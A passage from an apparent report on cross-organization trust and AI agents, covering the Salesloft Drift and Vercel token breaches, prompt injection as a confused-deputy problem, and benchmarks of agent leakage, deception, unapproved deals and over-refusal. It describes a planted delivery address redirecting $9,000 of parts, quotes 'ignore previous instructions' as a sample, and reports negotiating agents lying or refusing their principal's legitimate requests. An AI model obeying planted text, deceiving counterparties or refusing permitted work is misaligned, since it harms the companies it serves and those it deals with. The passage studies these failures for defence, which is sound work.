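- **Conditions.** If the group's list of issuers includes a cut-off date or a lower limit, software that can't apply the condition must reject the issuer and alert its operator.
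- **Return.** An expelled issuer can reapply with an honest account of what failed and commitments that outsiders can measure, much as Mozilla asked of Entrust.

None of this will make expulsion practical if A has nowhere else to go. Symantec's customers could get a certificate from another authority that browsers already trusted, but many still waited until the last moment. Before A could use a new provider, B and every other supplier would have to store the provider's key and match its accounts. A could register a second provider's key with B in advance and place a small order through that provider every few months to make sure the connection still works.

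## What follows when a trusted partner relies on someone else?

B knows which identity provider it depends on for A's orders, but both companies also depend on firms they have never heard of. This is transitive trust, in which a company relies on a party it never chose because a trusted partner relies on that party. For example, B's order system may run on a hosting company's servers, and C may plan its routes with an outside vendor's software. An intruder at the hosting company or the vendor could read A's delivery addresses, although A never agreed to deal with either firm.

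### Why trust doesn't pass along a chain

Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that A doesn't necessarily have reason to trust C just because A trusts B and B trusts C. Their objection is partly practical. If trust did extend this way, B could add to the things A relies on without A's consent, and A could no longer limit its own risks.

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives the everyday example of Bob, who recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always looked after his car well. But Carol did so because she would like to go out with Bob. His trust in her is justified and his recommendation is honest, yet Alice gets worse service than he does.

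Christianson also tries to prove the rule, to see where the proof breaks. He treats trust as a rule for forming beliefs:

```
A trusts B about X:
    if A believes that B says X, then A believes X
```

Now suppose C tells A that X is true. A might reason as follows:

1. If B had heard what C said, B would believe X, because B trusts C.
2. A trusts B's judgment, so A should believe whatever B would believe.
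3. So A should believe X.

The mistake is in step 1, which assumes that C's words mean the same to B as to A. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his secret key is a certain number. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key, so he learns the truth while Alice believes something false. The same problem could arise in freight. If C marks a crate "delivered" when it reaches the local depot, and B knows this, B is right to trust C's reports. But A would read the same report and wrongly expect the crate to be on its loading dock.

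The argument shows only that A's trust in C needs some further support, which A may well have. Christianson points out that reliance, unlike trust, does pass along a chain. If A relies on B for a delivery and B relies on C, then A relies on C whether it knows this or not. A needn't trust C much if it can check the result. It can count the parts in a crate, but it can't tell whether somebody at C copied A's production schedule. So the problem is more serious for data and authority than for goods.

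### Trust between Windows domains

Some systems pass trust along automatically. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing the accounts and computers on an organization's network. It groups them into domains, and related domains into a "forest". Microsoft's *What Are Domain and Forest Trusts?* describes a transitive trust as one that automatically extends to any other domain that either partner trusts.

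Every new domain in a forest gets a two-way transitive trust with its parent, according to Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory*. If a company's Paris and Tokyo offices each have a domain under headquarters, Tokyo's servers will accept a login from Paris even though nobody connected the two offices directly. Each server still checks permissions, so the login doesn't open every file.

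Trust extends less far between forests. An administrator can set up a trust between Forest 1 and Forest 2 that covers all the domains in both. But if Forest 2 also has a trust with Forest 3, that trust does not extend to Forest 1. Forest 1's administrators have to decide for themselves whether to trust Forest 3, which is roughly what Christianson and Harbison wanted.

Even a direct connection can give more access than intended. Each account has a security identifier (SID) that shows which domain created it. When an employee moves to a new domain, an administrator can copy the old SID into the new account's history so the employee keeps access to old files. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Trusts* explains that a malicious administrator in one forest could add the SID of another forest's administrator to an account's history, and the other forest's servers would then treat that account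 as their own administrator's.

Microsoft added two controls. SID filtering removes identifiers that come from outside the trusted domain, much as B should accept A's key only for A's orders. Selective authentication admits outside users only to computers that an administrator has explicitly allowed them to access.

Both have drawbacks. Filtering can lock out employees who depend on their old identifiers, and it breaks some groups that span domains. Selective authentication takes manual work, and Microsoft leaves it off by default. Unless administrators turn it on, users from a connected forest get the rights the host forest gives every logged-in user. Administrators can also turn filtering off. More than 20 years after Microsoft made filtering the default, a US Defense Department checklist published by STIG Viewer (2026) still includes a command for administrators to confirm that it is on.

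An Active Directory administrator can view a list of the domain's trusts, but organization A has no such list of the companies that organization B relies on.

### How many parties is A exposed to?

If A has ten partners and each of them has ten partners of its own, A is exposed to up to 10 + 100 = 110 parties. One further step adds another 1,000, for a total of 1,110. In general, *n* partners each and *k* steps give at most

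```
n + n² + ... + nᵏ
```

These are upper limits, and real figures should be lower because companies share many vendors. If A's ten partners each pick ten vendors at random from the same 30 companies, together they will use nearly all 30, so A is exposed to about 40 parties instead of 110. If those vendors also buy only from the same 30, further steps add very few parties.

But the overlap makes each vendor more dangerous. In this example, the average vendor serves more than three of A's ten partners, so a break-in at one vendor could reach A's data by several routes at once. It would also reach many of A's competitors.

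Narrow grants reduce the count without this drawback. If each partner passes A's data to only two of its ten vendors, the total after two steps is 10 + 20 = 30 parties. Suppose each party has a 1 percent chance each year of a break-in that exposes A's data, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in that year is about 67 percent with 110 parties, 26 percent with 30, and 10 percent with only the ten direct partners. A narrow grant also limits what an intruder gets, a benefit not reflected in the count.

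### August 2025: Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, such as the Salesforce databases where many companies keep customer records.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes the findings of Mandiant, a Google company. Between March and June 2025, an intruder used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, to download code and explore Salesloft's systems. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud servers and took customers' tokens. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had made it possible to get the tokens of any organization linked to Drift.

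From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used those tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce systems. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, according to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on August 20, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

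The known scope kept growing after the revocation. The dates below come from Salesloft, Google, and Sophos' *Advisory* (2025), a notice from another security company that used Drift:

| Date in 2025 | What customers learned |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft reports a problem with the Salesforce connection and says other Drift customers are unaffected |
| August 26 | Google publishes its report, which repeats that assurance |
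| August 27 | Salesloft warns that every Drift connection could be affected |
| August 28 | Google confirms that the intruder read a few Google email accounts through Drift on August 9 |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 6 | Salesloft traces the intrusion back to March |

So for a week, companies that had connected Drift only to their email had Salesloft's assurance that they didn't need to act. Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys (long-lived passwords for software) had to cancel the keys themselves.

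Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims. The intruder entered its Salesforce system on August 12 and copied the text of its customer support cases on August 17, in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on August 23. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all.

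Those customers may never have heard of Salesloft. They trusted Cloudflare, which had connected a chat agent, Drift, to the system where it kept their messages. No rule about delegation would have covered this, because the tokens were just text in a support ticket and nobody had delegated anything to Drift on the customers' behalf.

The breach affected two other companies that used Drift less severely. The identity company Okta found failed attempts to use a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce system. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* credits a rule that accepted connections only from approved internet addresses with blocking them. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce system was unaffected and that the breach had exposed one email account. According to Larsen and colleagues, the stolen email tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

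### April 2026: Context.ai and Vercel

The Vercel breach began with a connection that the company itself had never decided to make. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that Context.ai launched an office suite in June 2025 with AI agents that could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but its Google settings apparently let an employee approve this access.

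Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware that infected Context.ai around February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud servers, hired investigators, told one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Closing its servers would not have canceled tokens that Google had issued.

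According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark variables as "sensitive" so that nobody can read them back, and the attacker got only unmarked ones.

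Vercel published its bulletin on April 19 and at first identified a limited group of affected customers. It then searched its logs more widely and found a few more affected accounts, as well as some break-ins that seemed unrelated. Vercel closed the incident on October 16. It warned customers that deleting their Vercel accounts wouldn't make them safe, since a stolen password might still give access to another system.

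### How much of this depended on AI?

The OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classifies the breach as an AI incident because the attacker got in through the AI tool. (The entry's reasoning is AI-generated.) The classification is reasonable, but it explains little about the cause. In both incidents, the attacker stole tokens from a vendor's servers and used them directly. Neither company's account mentions anyone tricking a model, and stealing the same tokens from a calendar app would have given the attacker the same access.

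A third attack, which began between these two, supports this reading. It used the same method and didn't need an AI agent. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that, starting in late October 2025, attackers broke into Gainsight, another business application, and used tokens stolen from it to enter customers' Salesforce systems.

AI probably mattered more to how much access was granted at Vercel. An agent meant to work across someone's applications has an obvious reason to ask for access to all of them, whereas a calendar app needs only a calendar. The agent may also need to keep its tokens so it can work while the user is away. Drift is a weaker example, because an ordinary chat program could have used the same connection to Salesforce.

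### Remedies and their costs

A could forbid B to pass on its data or authority without consent. This would stop B from adding to A's risks without A's knowledge, but ten partners with ten vendors each could send A 100 requests, and A's staff would soon start approving them without reading them. The rule also wouldn't have helped much in either incident. Drift's customers had chosen Drift themselves, and Salesloft hadn't delegated anything to the thief. Such a clause in Vercel's contracts with its customers might not have stopped one employee from clicking "Allow All".

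Alternatively, B could promise to cover any loss that C causes. Christianson mentions a scheme in which parties underwrite each other this way. This kind of trust does pass along a chain, because A needs to trust only B's promise to pay. The promise would work for a $400 freight charge. It would be less useful if C leaked a production schedule, whose value A might struggle to prove, or if B were too small to pay.

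**Separate credentials** are worth having, but the Drift breach shows their limits. Drift's customers already had their own tokens, but the intruder could reach all of them from one place. A vendor would also need to lock each customer's tokens with a different key and store those keys elsewhere. Even then, an intruder who controlled the running software could use each token once it was unlocked, as the DigiNotar intruder did with that company's unlocked keys. Separate credentials do make it possible to cut off one customer's connection without disturbing the rest.

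Okta's address rule would have stopped a thief who used the stolen tokens from another network. But CyberScoop reports that many companies avoid such rules because setting them up is manual, often laborious, and requires help from every vendor in the chain. A could reserve them for the few connections that reach money or confidential plans.

Many vendors already disclose their subcontractors. Salesloft announced three new ones for services that include Drift, with start dates between February 9 and May 30, 2026. If A's ten partners all did the same, A would receive 30 notices in under four months, and it couldn't tell from the names which subcontractors could read its data. Partners may also resist giving details, since their choice of vendors can be commercially sensitive. Vercel would have had no reason to list Context.ai as a subcontractor. Disclosure would be more useful if B reported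 only the vendors that can reach A's data, and said what each can reach.

Limiting chains to two steps would remove up to 1,000 of the 1,110 parties. But such a limit is easy to get around by accident, because B can start a new chain by booking freight under its own authority. It also would not have protected Drift's direct customers, who were one step from the break-in. Williams's mailing-list message *Five Theses on Security Protocols* (2010) proposes a stricter rule, which is to use transitive trust only to set up direct trust, or within something about the size of a corporation. Under that rule, A could let B introduce it to C, but would then make its own arrangement with C. This is manageable for one freight company, but becomes a burden if C hires a different local carrier for every delivery.

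An approval list for connected applications would probably have prevented the Vercel breach, if Context.ai wasn't on it. Administrators would have had to approve the connection, and "Allow All" should have made them hesitate. The drawback is that employees have to wait for tools they want, and some will use personal accounts instead. But hundreds of companies would have approved Drift, so approval also needs to limit what an application may do, and it should expire. After the Drift breach, Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from Salesforce, reconnected them one at a time under stricter controls, and began replacing their credentials every week.

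A should probably start with the approval list, because it can review that without anyone else's cooperation. Its administrators could look up which applications staff have connected, remove the unused ones, and narrow the permissions of the rest. They could then ask B which outside companies can read A's orders. A's staff may also have pasted passwords into B's support forms, and it would be sensible to change those passwords without waiting for a breach.

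## What goes wrong because the agent interprets what it reads?

Even if A has narrowed every connected application's permissions, B checks every signature, and C rejects any permission that A didn't mean it to have, A's agent can still misuse a permission, because it decides what to do by interpreting what it reads. Routers and programs that check tokens follow fixed rules. A language model takes in A's instructions, B's price list and a message from C as one body of text and works out its next step from all of it. Zhou and Zhang identify this mixing of instructions with outside information as a basic difference from ordinary software, whose programmers keep the two apart.

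### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A simpler version of the problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

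Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't reject every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to use other directories. It could have rejected the billing file by name, but the same directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another.

Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and couldn't specify which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

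### A valid permission, misused

Suppose A's agent is allowed to change the delivery address on A's orders at B, and it also reads C's delivery notices. An intruder at C writes in one notice that A's usual depot has closed and that all open orders should go to 40 Harbour Road. A's agent asks B to change the address. B correctly confirms that the request comes from A's agent, that A has authorized the agent to change addresses, and that the orders belong to A. B then ships $9,000 of parts to a thief.

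A capability wouldn't have helped here, because the agent used the right authority on the right orders. The problem was its reason for acting, which came from a party with no say over where A's goods go. This is why Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. They distinguish a record of who gave authority to whom from a record of where each piece of information came from, and would check both whenever an agent calls a tool. B can check the record of authority, but only A's software has the information that the new address came from C.

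A clerk at A might believe the same notice, but Reid and colleagues point out that many copies of an agent can share one flaw, unlike a workforce of people who think independently. A sentence that fools A's agent may also fool the agents of every other customer that uses the same product.

### Instructions that spread

The planted line could also tell the agent to repeat it in every message it sends. If A's agent then wrote to supplier D, D's agent might obey the line and pass it on. Reid and colleagues call this cascading infection and warn that each company would see only a small oddity, such as a strangely worded request.

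A simple model shows when such a text would spread. If each affected agent passes it to *k* others and a fraction *p* of them obey, each affected agent produces *k* × *p* more. With five contacts and 10 percent obeying, that is 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. With 40 percent obeying, it is 2, so new cases double each round and pass 1,000 after ten rounds, as long as enough unaffected agents remain. Agents therefore don't have to be perfect to stop an outbreak, although even a small outbreak could seriously damage the first few companies.

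The best-known public record of such instructions comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from about 72 hours. It identifies 506 posts, or 2.6 percent, containing instructions aimed at the agents reading them. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all identical, telling readers to upvote the post and follow another account.

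These 506 posts are attempts, and nobody knows how many succeeded, because Simula analyzed the text of the posts and did not observe whether any agent obeyed. Its summary calls manipulation between agents "both effective and scalable", which goes beyond this evidence. The agents also may not have come up with the attacks themselves. Riegler, one of the report's two authors, says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the worst accounts had been instructed to behave as they did.

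Moltbook shows that when agents gather somewhere to read posts, people will plant instructions there within days. It also shows a weakness in checking content once and then trusting it. Reid and colleagues cite a separate finding that anyone could edit an existing post on the site without logging in, so a post could change after someone had checked it.

### Confidential information

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) used controlled experiments to measure how often attacks succeed against an assistant that arranges travel, insurance or a home purchase with a service provider's agent. The assistant could read its user's emails, calendar and financial records, and could send emails or change appointments. In 864 attacks, the provider's agent tried to extract private information or get the assistant to do something harmful, always with a plausible business reason. One attack tried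 to get the assistant to cancel a fertility consultation on the grounds that this would make house hunting less stressful.

The researchers tested seven models. On the travel tasks, attempts to extract private information succeeded least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (28 percent) and most often against GPT-5 (89 percent). Attempts to cause a harmful action or choice succeeded least often against Claude Haiku 3.5 (2 percent) and most often against GPT-5 (55 percent).

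Information relevant to the task leaked most often. In attacks aimed at health details, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed them 96 percent of the time during insurance tasks, compared with 50 percent during home purchases. An insurer needs some health information, so the assistant has to judge how much detail to give, which an ordinary permission to read the medical file doesn't specify. It might need to disclose that a customer takes regular medication, for instance, but not which drug or why.

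The companies behind all seven models have since released newer ones, so these percentages are out of date. The test also had no human approvals and gave the assistant no way to check the provider's claims against a trusted source, though a real company could add both. Another language model simulated the user's files and tools.

Newer work finds similar problems in negotiation. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, as negotiators over refunds, bills, rents and sales. Each had a limit it was not allowed to exceed, a range in which it had to ask its principal before agreeing, and private facts to protect. The principal tightened the limit partway through in 30 percent of the situations. The other side followed a fixed program, so every model faced the same opponent.

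The results varied widely:

| What happened | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| The agent reached the right outcome without breaching a duty | 6–75% of episodes |
| It revealed its principal's limit | 2–80% of episodes |
| It made a deal or shared a document without the required approval | 2–23% of episodes |
| It followed an instruction planted in the other side's message | 5–57% of episodes with such an instruction |

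Overall, 48 percent of the agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, so A can't tell from a signed deal whether its agent behaved properly.

Liu also measured what a leaked limit costs. Suppose A will pay up to $10,000 for some parts and the best price it could get is $9,000. The score is the share of that possible saving that A keeps:

```
score = (limit − price paid) / (limit − best possible price)
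```

At a price of $9,300, the score is 700 / 1,000 = 0.70. A careful rule-based negotiator that Liu wrote for comparison also averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit and changed nothing else, the average fell to zero because the opponent offered exactly the limit and held there. Liu made the opponent harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit revealed to them, so a real leak might lower the score less.

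The study left out the closed models that most companies would buy, and it ran its models with reasoning turned off or set low. The rule-based negotiator reached the right outcome without a breach 92 percent of the time, so better performance is possible.

An agent can also protect secrets so strictly that it stops being useful. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models and counted a failure whenever an agent leaked a secret, gave in to pressure or refused its own principal's legitimate requests. Nine models failed in at most 20 percent of cases. Three failed in at least 53 percent, and nearly all of their failures were refusals, such as declining to summarize the principal's own notes. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone, so the company has an interest in how people see this problem.

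GPT-5 was among the three that refused too much, although it had leaked the most in ConVerse. This may be because Li and Shi gave each agent a briefing that listed what to withhold, while Gomaa and colleagues scattered private details through emails the assistant needed for its work. A should therefore test an agent on documents like its own instead of relying on a published leak rate. The test should also use an AI counterpart, because *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) finds that models disclose more personal data when told the recipient is an AI agent than when told it is a person.

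### Bargaining that breaks the rules

A's agent might keep A's secrets but lie to B, perhaps by inventing a lower quote from D. A may have promised B in their contract to deal fairly, but Reid and colleagues observe that whether A keeps this promise depends on how its agent interprets the task at the time. They describe two forms of deception from earlier research. An agent may misstate its position to get a deal, or it may behave well until the stakes are high and then break its word.

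An agent can learn to deceive without being told to. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models as buyers and sellers and also trained a small one, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the gains it made in bargaining. The training produced deceptive behavior under several different settings. A company that rewards its purchasing agent only for low prices could accidentally teach it to deceive.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) covers newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. One of its conversations between them contains a false claim about costs, though according to the study, the example doesn't establish an intent to deceive or show that the claim persuaded anyone. In other negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it had the figure for what the item was worth to it or had cost it. A few lines of ordinary code could catch that mistake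 by comparing the price with that figure, but they couldn't verify whether D had really made a lower offer.

Agents can also break a host's rules without saying anything false. Many marketplaces would forbid sellers to fix prices, but pricing agents might each learn to keep prices high because undercutting a rival only starts a price war. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms didn't use language models and had no direct way to communicate. The marketplace would have to look for signs of coordination in the prices, since no message would reveal it and each seller's agent would appear to be doing its job.

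### Home rules and host rules

Even an honest agent can break a rule when A's rules conflict with B's. Suppose A tells its agent to get three quotes for every purchase and show each supplier the lowest one, but B's terms make its quotes confidential. The agent has valid permission to read B's quote, and it sends the quote to D because A told it to. Differing definitions caused the trouble with order totals, but here A and B may agree on what "quote" and "confidential" mean. The agent either didn't know B's rule or gave A's rule priority.

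A could solve part of this by giving the agent B's terms to read. But then the agent must treat some text from B's system as binding, and planted instructions also arrive as text from B's system. If the agent ignores all of that text, it will break B's rules, but if it obeys all of it, anyone who can write in B's system can control the agent.

One way out, based on attenuation, is to let the host's text narrow what the agent does but never widen it. This fits Zhou and Zhang's principle that outside information may inform a decision without granting authority. The agent could then accept "do not share this quote" but not "send open orders to 40 Harbour Road". The rule isn't quite enough, because B could write "do not buy from other suppliers this month", which also narrows what the agent may do. A could let B restrict only what happens in B's system or to B's information, and have the agent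 ask a person about anything else. The agent should also ask when it can't satisfy both companies, for example if A requires it to keep a copy of every quote and B requires it to delete them.

There is little evidence on how often agents get this wrong. ConVerse and Liu's benchmark both measure harm to the agent's own side, so an agent could score well while breaking the host's rules. Liu designed a check for false claims to the other party, but the published results don't use it.

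### Defenses and what they cost

Telling the agent to be careful is the simplest defense, and its results are disappointing. Li and Shi wrote seven rules for loyal behavior and found that reducing leaks led to more refusals. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), which tested eight models in more than 300 scenarios, finds that instructions about how to share information discreetly can increase partial disclosures. For instance, an agent told it may describe a health problem in general terms might mention one it would otherwise have left out.

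A more reliable approach is to keep outside text away from the agent that acts. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) puts two filters around the assistant from ConVerse. One converts each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as a price, a date and a room type. A language model fills in the form, then an ordinary program checks every entry and deletes anything that doesn't fit. The assistant sees a hotel's name only as a label such as "hotel_3", so naming a hotel "ignore previous instructions" has no effect.

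The other filter edits the user's data before the assistant sees it. It might replace a home address with "the Paris area" or an exact age with "adult". It never receives the provider's messages, so the provider can't manipulate it into revealing more.

On the travel tasks, the two filters together had these effects:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Harmful actions or choices | Share of the task completed |
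|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% → 7% | 4% → 1% | 95.2% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% → 9% | 33% → 2% | 90.5% → 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% → 8% | 19% → 1% | 83.1% → 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89% → 8% | 55% → 3% | 96.6% → 95.6% |

The last column comes from the privacy tests. Two models completed more of the task with the filters, perhaps because they had less irrelevant text to process. The other two completed slightly less, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

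That is a small loss for so much protection, but the loss may be larger outside the test. Abdelnabi and Gomaa helped create both the benchmark and the defense, and the filters' rules came from earlier conversations in the same three fields. If B offered a substitute for a sold-out part and the form had no place for substitutes, the offer would never reach A's agent. Protection also varied by task. Averaged over all three fields, Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked in 17 percent of the privacy attacks.

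A fixed form also wouldn't have kept A from losing $9,000 of parts. A delivery notice needs an address field, and 40 Harbour Road is a valid address. A's software has to record that the address came from C.

One way to do this is to label each piece of information when it arrives and keep the label on anything derived from it. A could then require that any new delivery address come from its own address book. ToolFence, a research system that Zhou and Zhang discuss, similarly checks the sources of sensitive values before a tool call goes ahead. The drawback is that when a depot really does move, someone at A has to update the address book before deliveries can continue. Labels can also get lost when a model summarizes several messages or information passes to another company, and A would then have to treat the result as untrusted.

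Some research systems go further and set the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't suit conversations between agents, since A's agent can't plan a negotiation completely before it receives B's offer. It could still suit a routine reorder, where the part, price and address are known in advance.

A separate program can check each of the agent's actions before it happens. It can enforce the spending limit, the list of approved suppliers and the need for a person's consent without exception, whatever messages the agent reads. But when Liu added such a program to one model, the share of negotiations that ended well didn't substantially increase. This makes sense because the program only blocks forbidden deals and doesn't help the model find good ones.

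### Will better models solve the problem?

In ConVerse's travel tasks, attempts to cause harmful actions or choices succeeded 4 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 55 percent of the time against GPT-5. Both models completed about 95 percent of the work. This suggests that an agent doesn't have to be easy to manipulate to be useful, and that other developers could presumably close much of the gap.

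Progress on protecting confidential information looks less certain. The models that completed more of the work in ConVerse tended to leak more. Liu found that larger models in the same family tended to do better overall, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. These results don't rule out a large improvement in newer models.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 4 percent chance of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 percent would reduce this to about 10 percent, but A might still not want to risk its whole purchasing budget on those odds.

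The stronger reason for limits is that intelligence can't make up for missing information. If the notice about the depot comes from C's real account and looks like every earlier notice, even a brilliant agent can't tell from the text that an intruder wrote it. The agent could decide to call someone to check, but a rule requiring the call would work even when the agent saw no reason for doubt. Companies already limit employees they trust, for example by not letting one person both request and approve a payment.

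The agent can still make bad decisions within its limits, such as the $9,000 order for the wrong parts, and a guard that checks prices won't detect a hint about A's production plans in a friendly message. A therefore needs a capable model to make such failures rare and external limits to keep the damage from each one manageable.

Withholding secrets from the agent altogether often works better than either. For example, A could keep its maximum price in a separate program that reports only whether a particular offer is acceptable. The agent couldn't reveal the price because it would never have seen it, though it might bargain less skillfully as a result.

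## How can permission be withdrawn and actions traced across organizations?

When an agent makes bad decisions within its limits, its owner needs to stop it. A can shut down its own purchasing agent in seconds, but a helper agent or a thief may hold a copy of a token that B still accepts. B therefore has to learn that A has withdrawn the permission. The surest way is for B to ask A before every action, but B then loses the speed and independence of checking tokens locally.

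### How many actions get through?

Companies have four main ways to handle this.

1. **Short-lived tokens.** The agent has to keep renewing its token, and A withdraws permission by refusing to renew it. B does no extra work but honors the old token until it expires.
2. **Status lists.** A publishes a signed list with one bit for each token, which shows whether the token is still valid. A list covering a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression, so B can download all of it every few minutes. A then can't tell which token B is checking.
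3. **Pushed signals.** A sends B a message as soon as it withdraws a permission. This usually takes seconds, but if a message goes missing, B hears nothing and assumes all is well. Regular test messages would help B notice a broken connection.
4. **Live checks.** B asks A before each action, with the delays, outages and loss of privacy that this brings.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a simple formula for how much an agent can do after its owner has withdrawn permission:

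```
actions = actions per second × (maximum age of B's information + delivery delay)
```

For an agent that takes two actions a second, with no delivery delay except for the pushed signal, the worst cases are:

| Method | Longest gap | Actions after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Token that lasts a day, with no other check | 24 hours | 172,800 |
| Token that lasts ten minutes | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
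| Status list that B downloads every five minutes | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Pushed signal that takes five seconds | 5 seconds | 10 |
| Live check | None | Only an action already under way |

If A withdraws permission at a random moment, the five-minute list lets through about 300 actions on average. If A also takes two minutes to publish each new list, the worst case rises from 600 to 840.

The number of actions is a poor guide to the harm, since a single $9,000 order matters more to B than 600 catalogue searches. A five-minute list also might not have stopped the data theft at Cloudflare, where the intruder who used Drift's tokens copied the company's support cases in just over three minutes. B could use the list for catalogue searches and a live check for large orders, which are rare enough that a short delay does little harm.

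### When B's information is too old

A thief who steals a token and blocks B's downloads of the revocation list can keep the token looking valid indefinitely if B keeps using its last copy. Web browsers long had this weakness because most accepted a website's certificate when a revocation check got no answer. An attacker who could intercept the connection could often block the check too.

Under Reece's requirement R7, B must be able to confirm offline that the revocation information is genuine and set a limit on its age. If the limit is five minutes and B's list is six minutes old, B refuses the order even though the list shows the token as valid. B should also reject any list older than one it has already received. VERA's revocation log includes a signed count of its entries, so a host that has received a log with 40 revocations won't later accept a copy with 38.

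B also refuses legitimate orders when its copy of the list is out of date. If A can't publish a new list for an hour, B will refuse A's agent for about 55 minutes. Someone could deliberately disrupt A's business this way by blocking downloads of the list. A can reduce the risk by letting other companies host copies, since the list's signature protects it from changes, but A's own signing server still has to work.

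Reece would set the limit according to the stakes. B might accept a day-old list for catalogue searches and a five-minute-old list for orders, but require a live answer for a new delivery address. A and B should also agree on how A's staff can order by phone during an outage.

### Withdrawing one link

Permissions can reach the same agent by more than one route, which complicates revocation. Imagine that A lets suppliers B and D see its warehouse's address and opening hours. Both use freight company C, so both pass the permission to C's planning agent, which passes it to a local carrier's agent:

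```
A → B → C → local carrier
A → D → C
```

B then stops using C and withdraws its link. Many systems would cancel everything below that link, including C's access and the local carrier's. D's deliveries would then fail, although D had changed nothing. A system could also cancel too little. If D weren't involved and A withdrew B's permission, a system that canceled only what A could see might leave C's access in place.

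VERA instead removes authority only from agents that have no other valid route to it:

```
agents that lose authority = agents reachable from A before the withdrawal
                             minus agents still reachable afterwards
```

Nobody loses authority when B withdraws its link to C, because the route through D survives. If B and D both withdraw, C and the local carrier lose their authority. Software has to process the two withdrawals together, because if it processed them separately and combined the results, each calculation would include the other route and nothing would be cancelled. Liu, Yu and Jiang tried this shortcut on about 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and in about 21 percent of cases it missed at least one agent that should have lost authority. This error would do the most harm during a suspected break-in, when a company may well withdraw many links at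 once.

The researchers also built workflows with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single link. Canceling everything below the link gave the right answer in 35.7 percent of cases. Canceling only within one organization was right in 49 percent, and it missed some agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organization. VERA was guaranteed to be right every time because the researchers used its rule to define the right answer. They also designed the workflows, so the percentages don't measure how often real companies would have this problem. The more useful result is that a host could check the answer from signed records without asking a central service.

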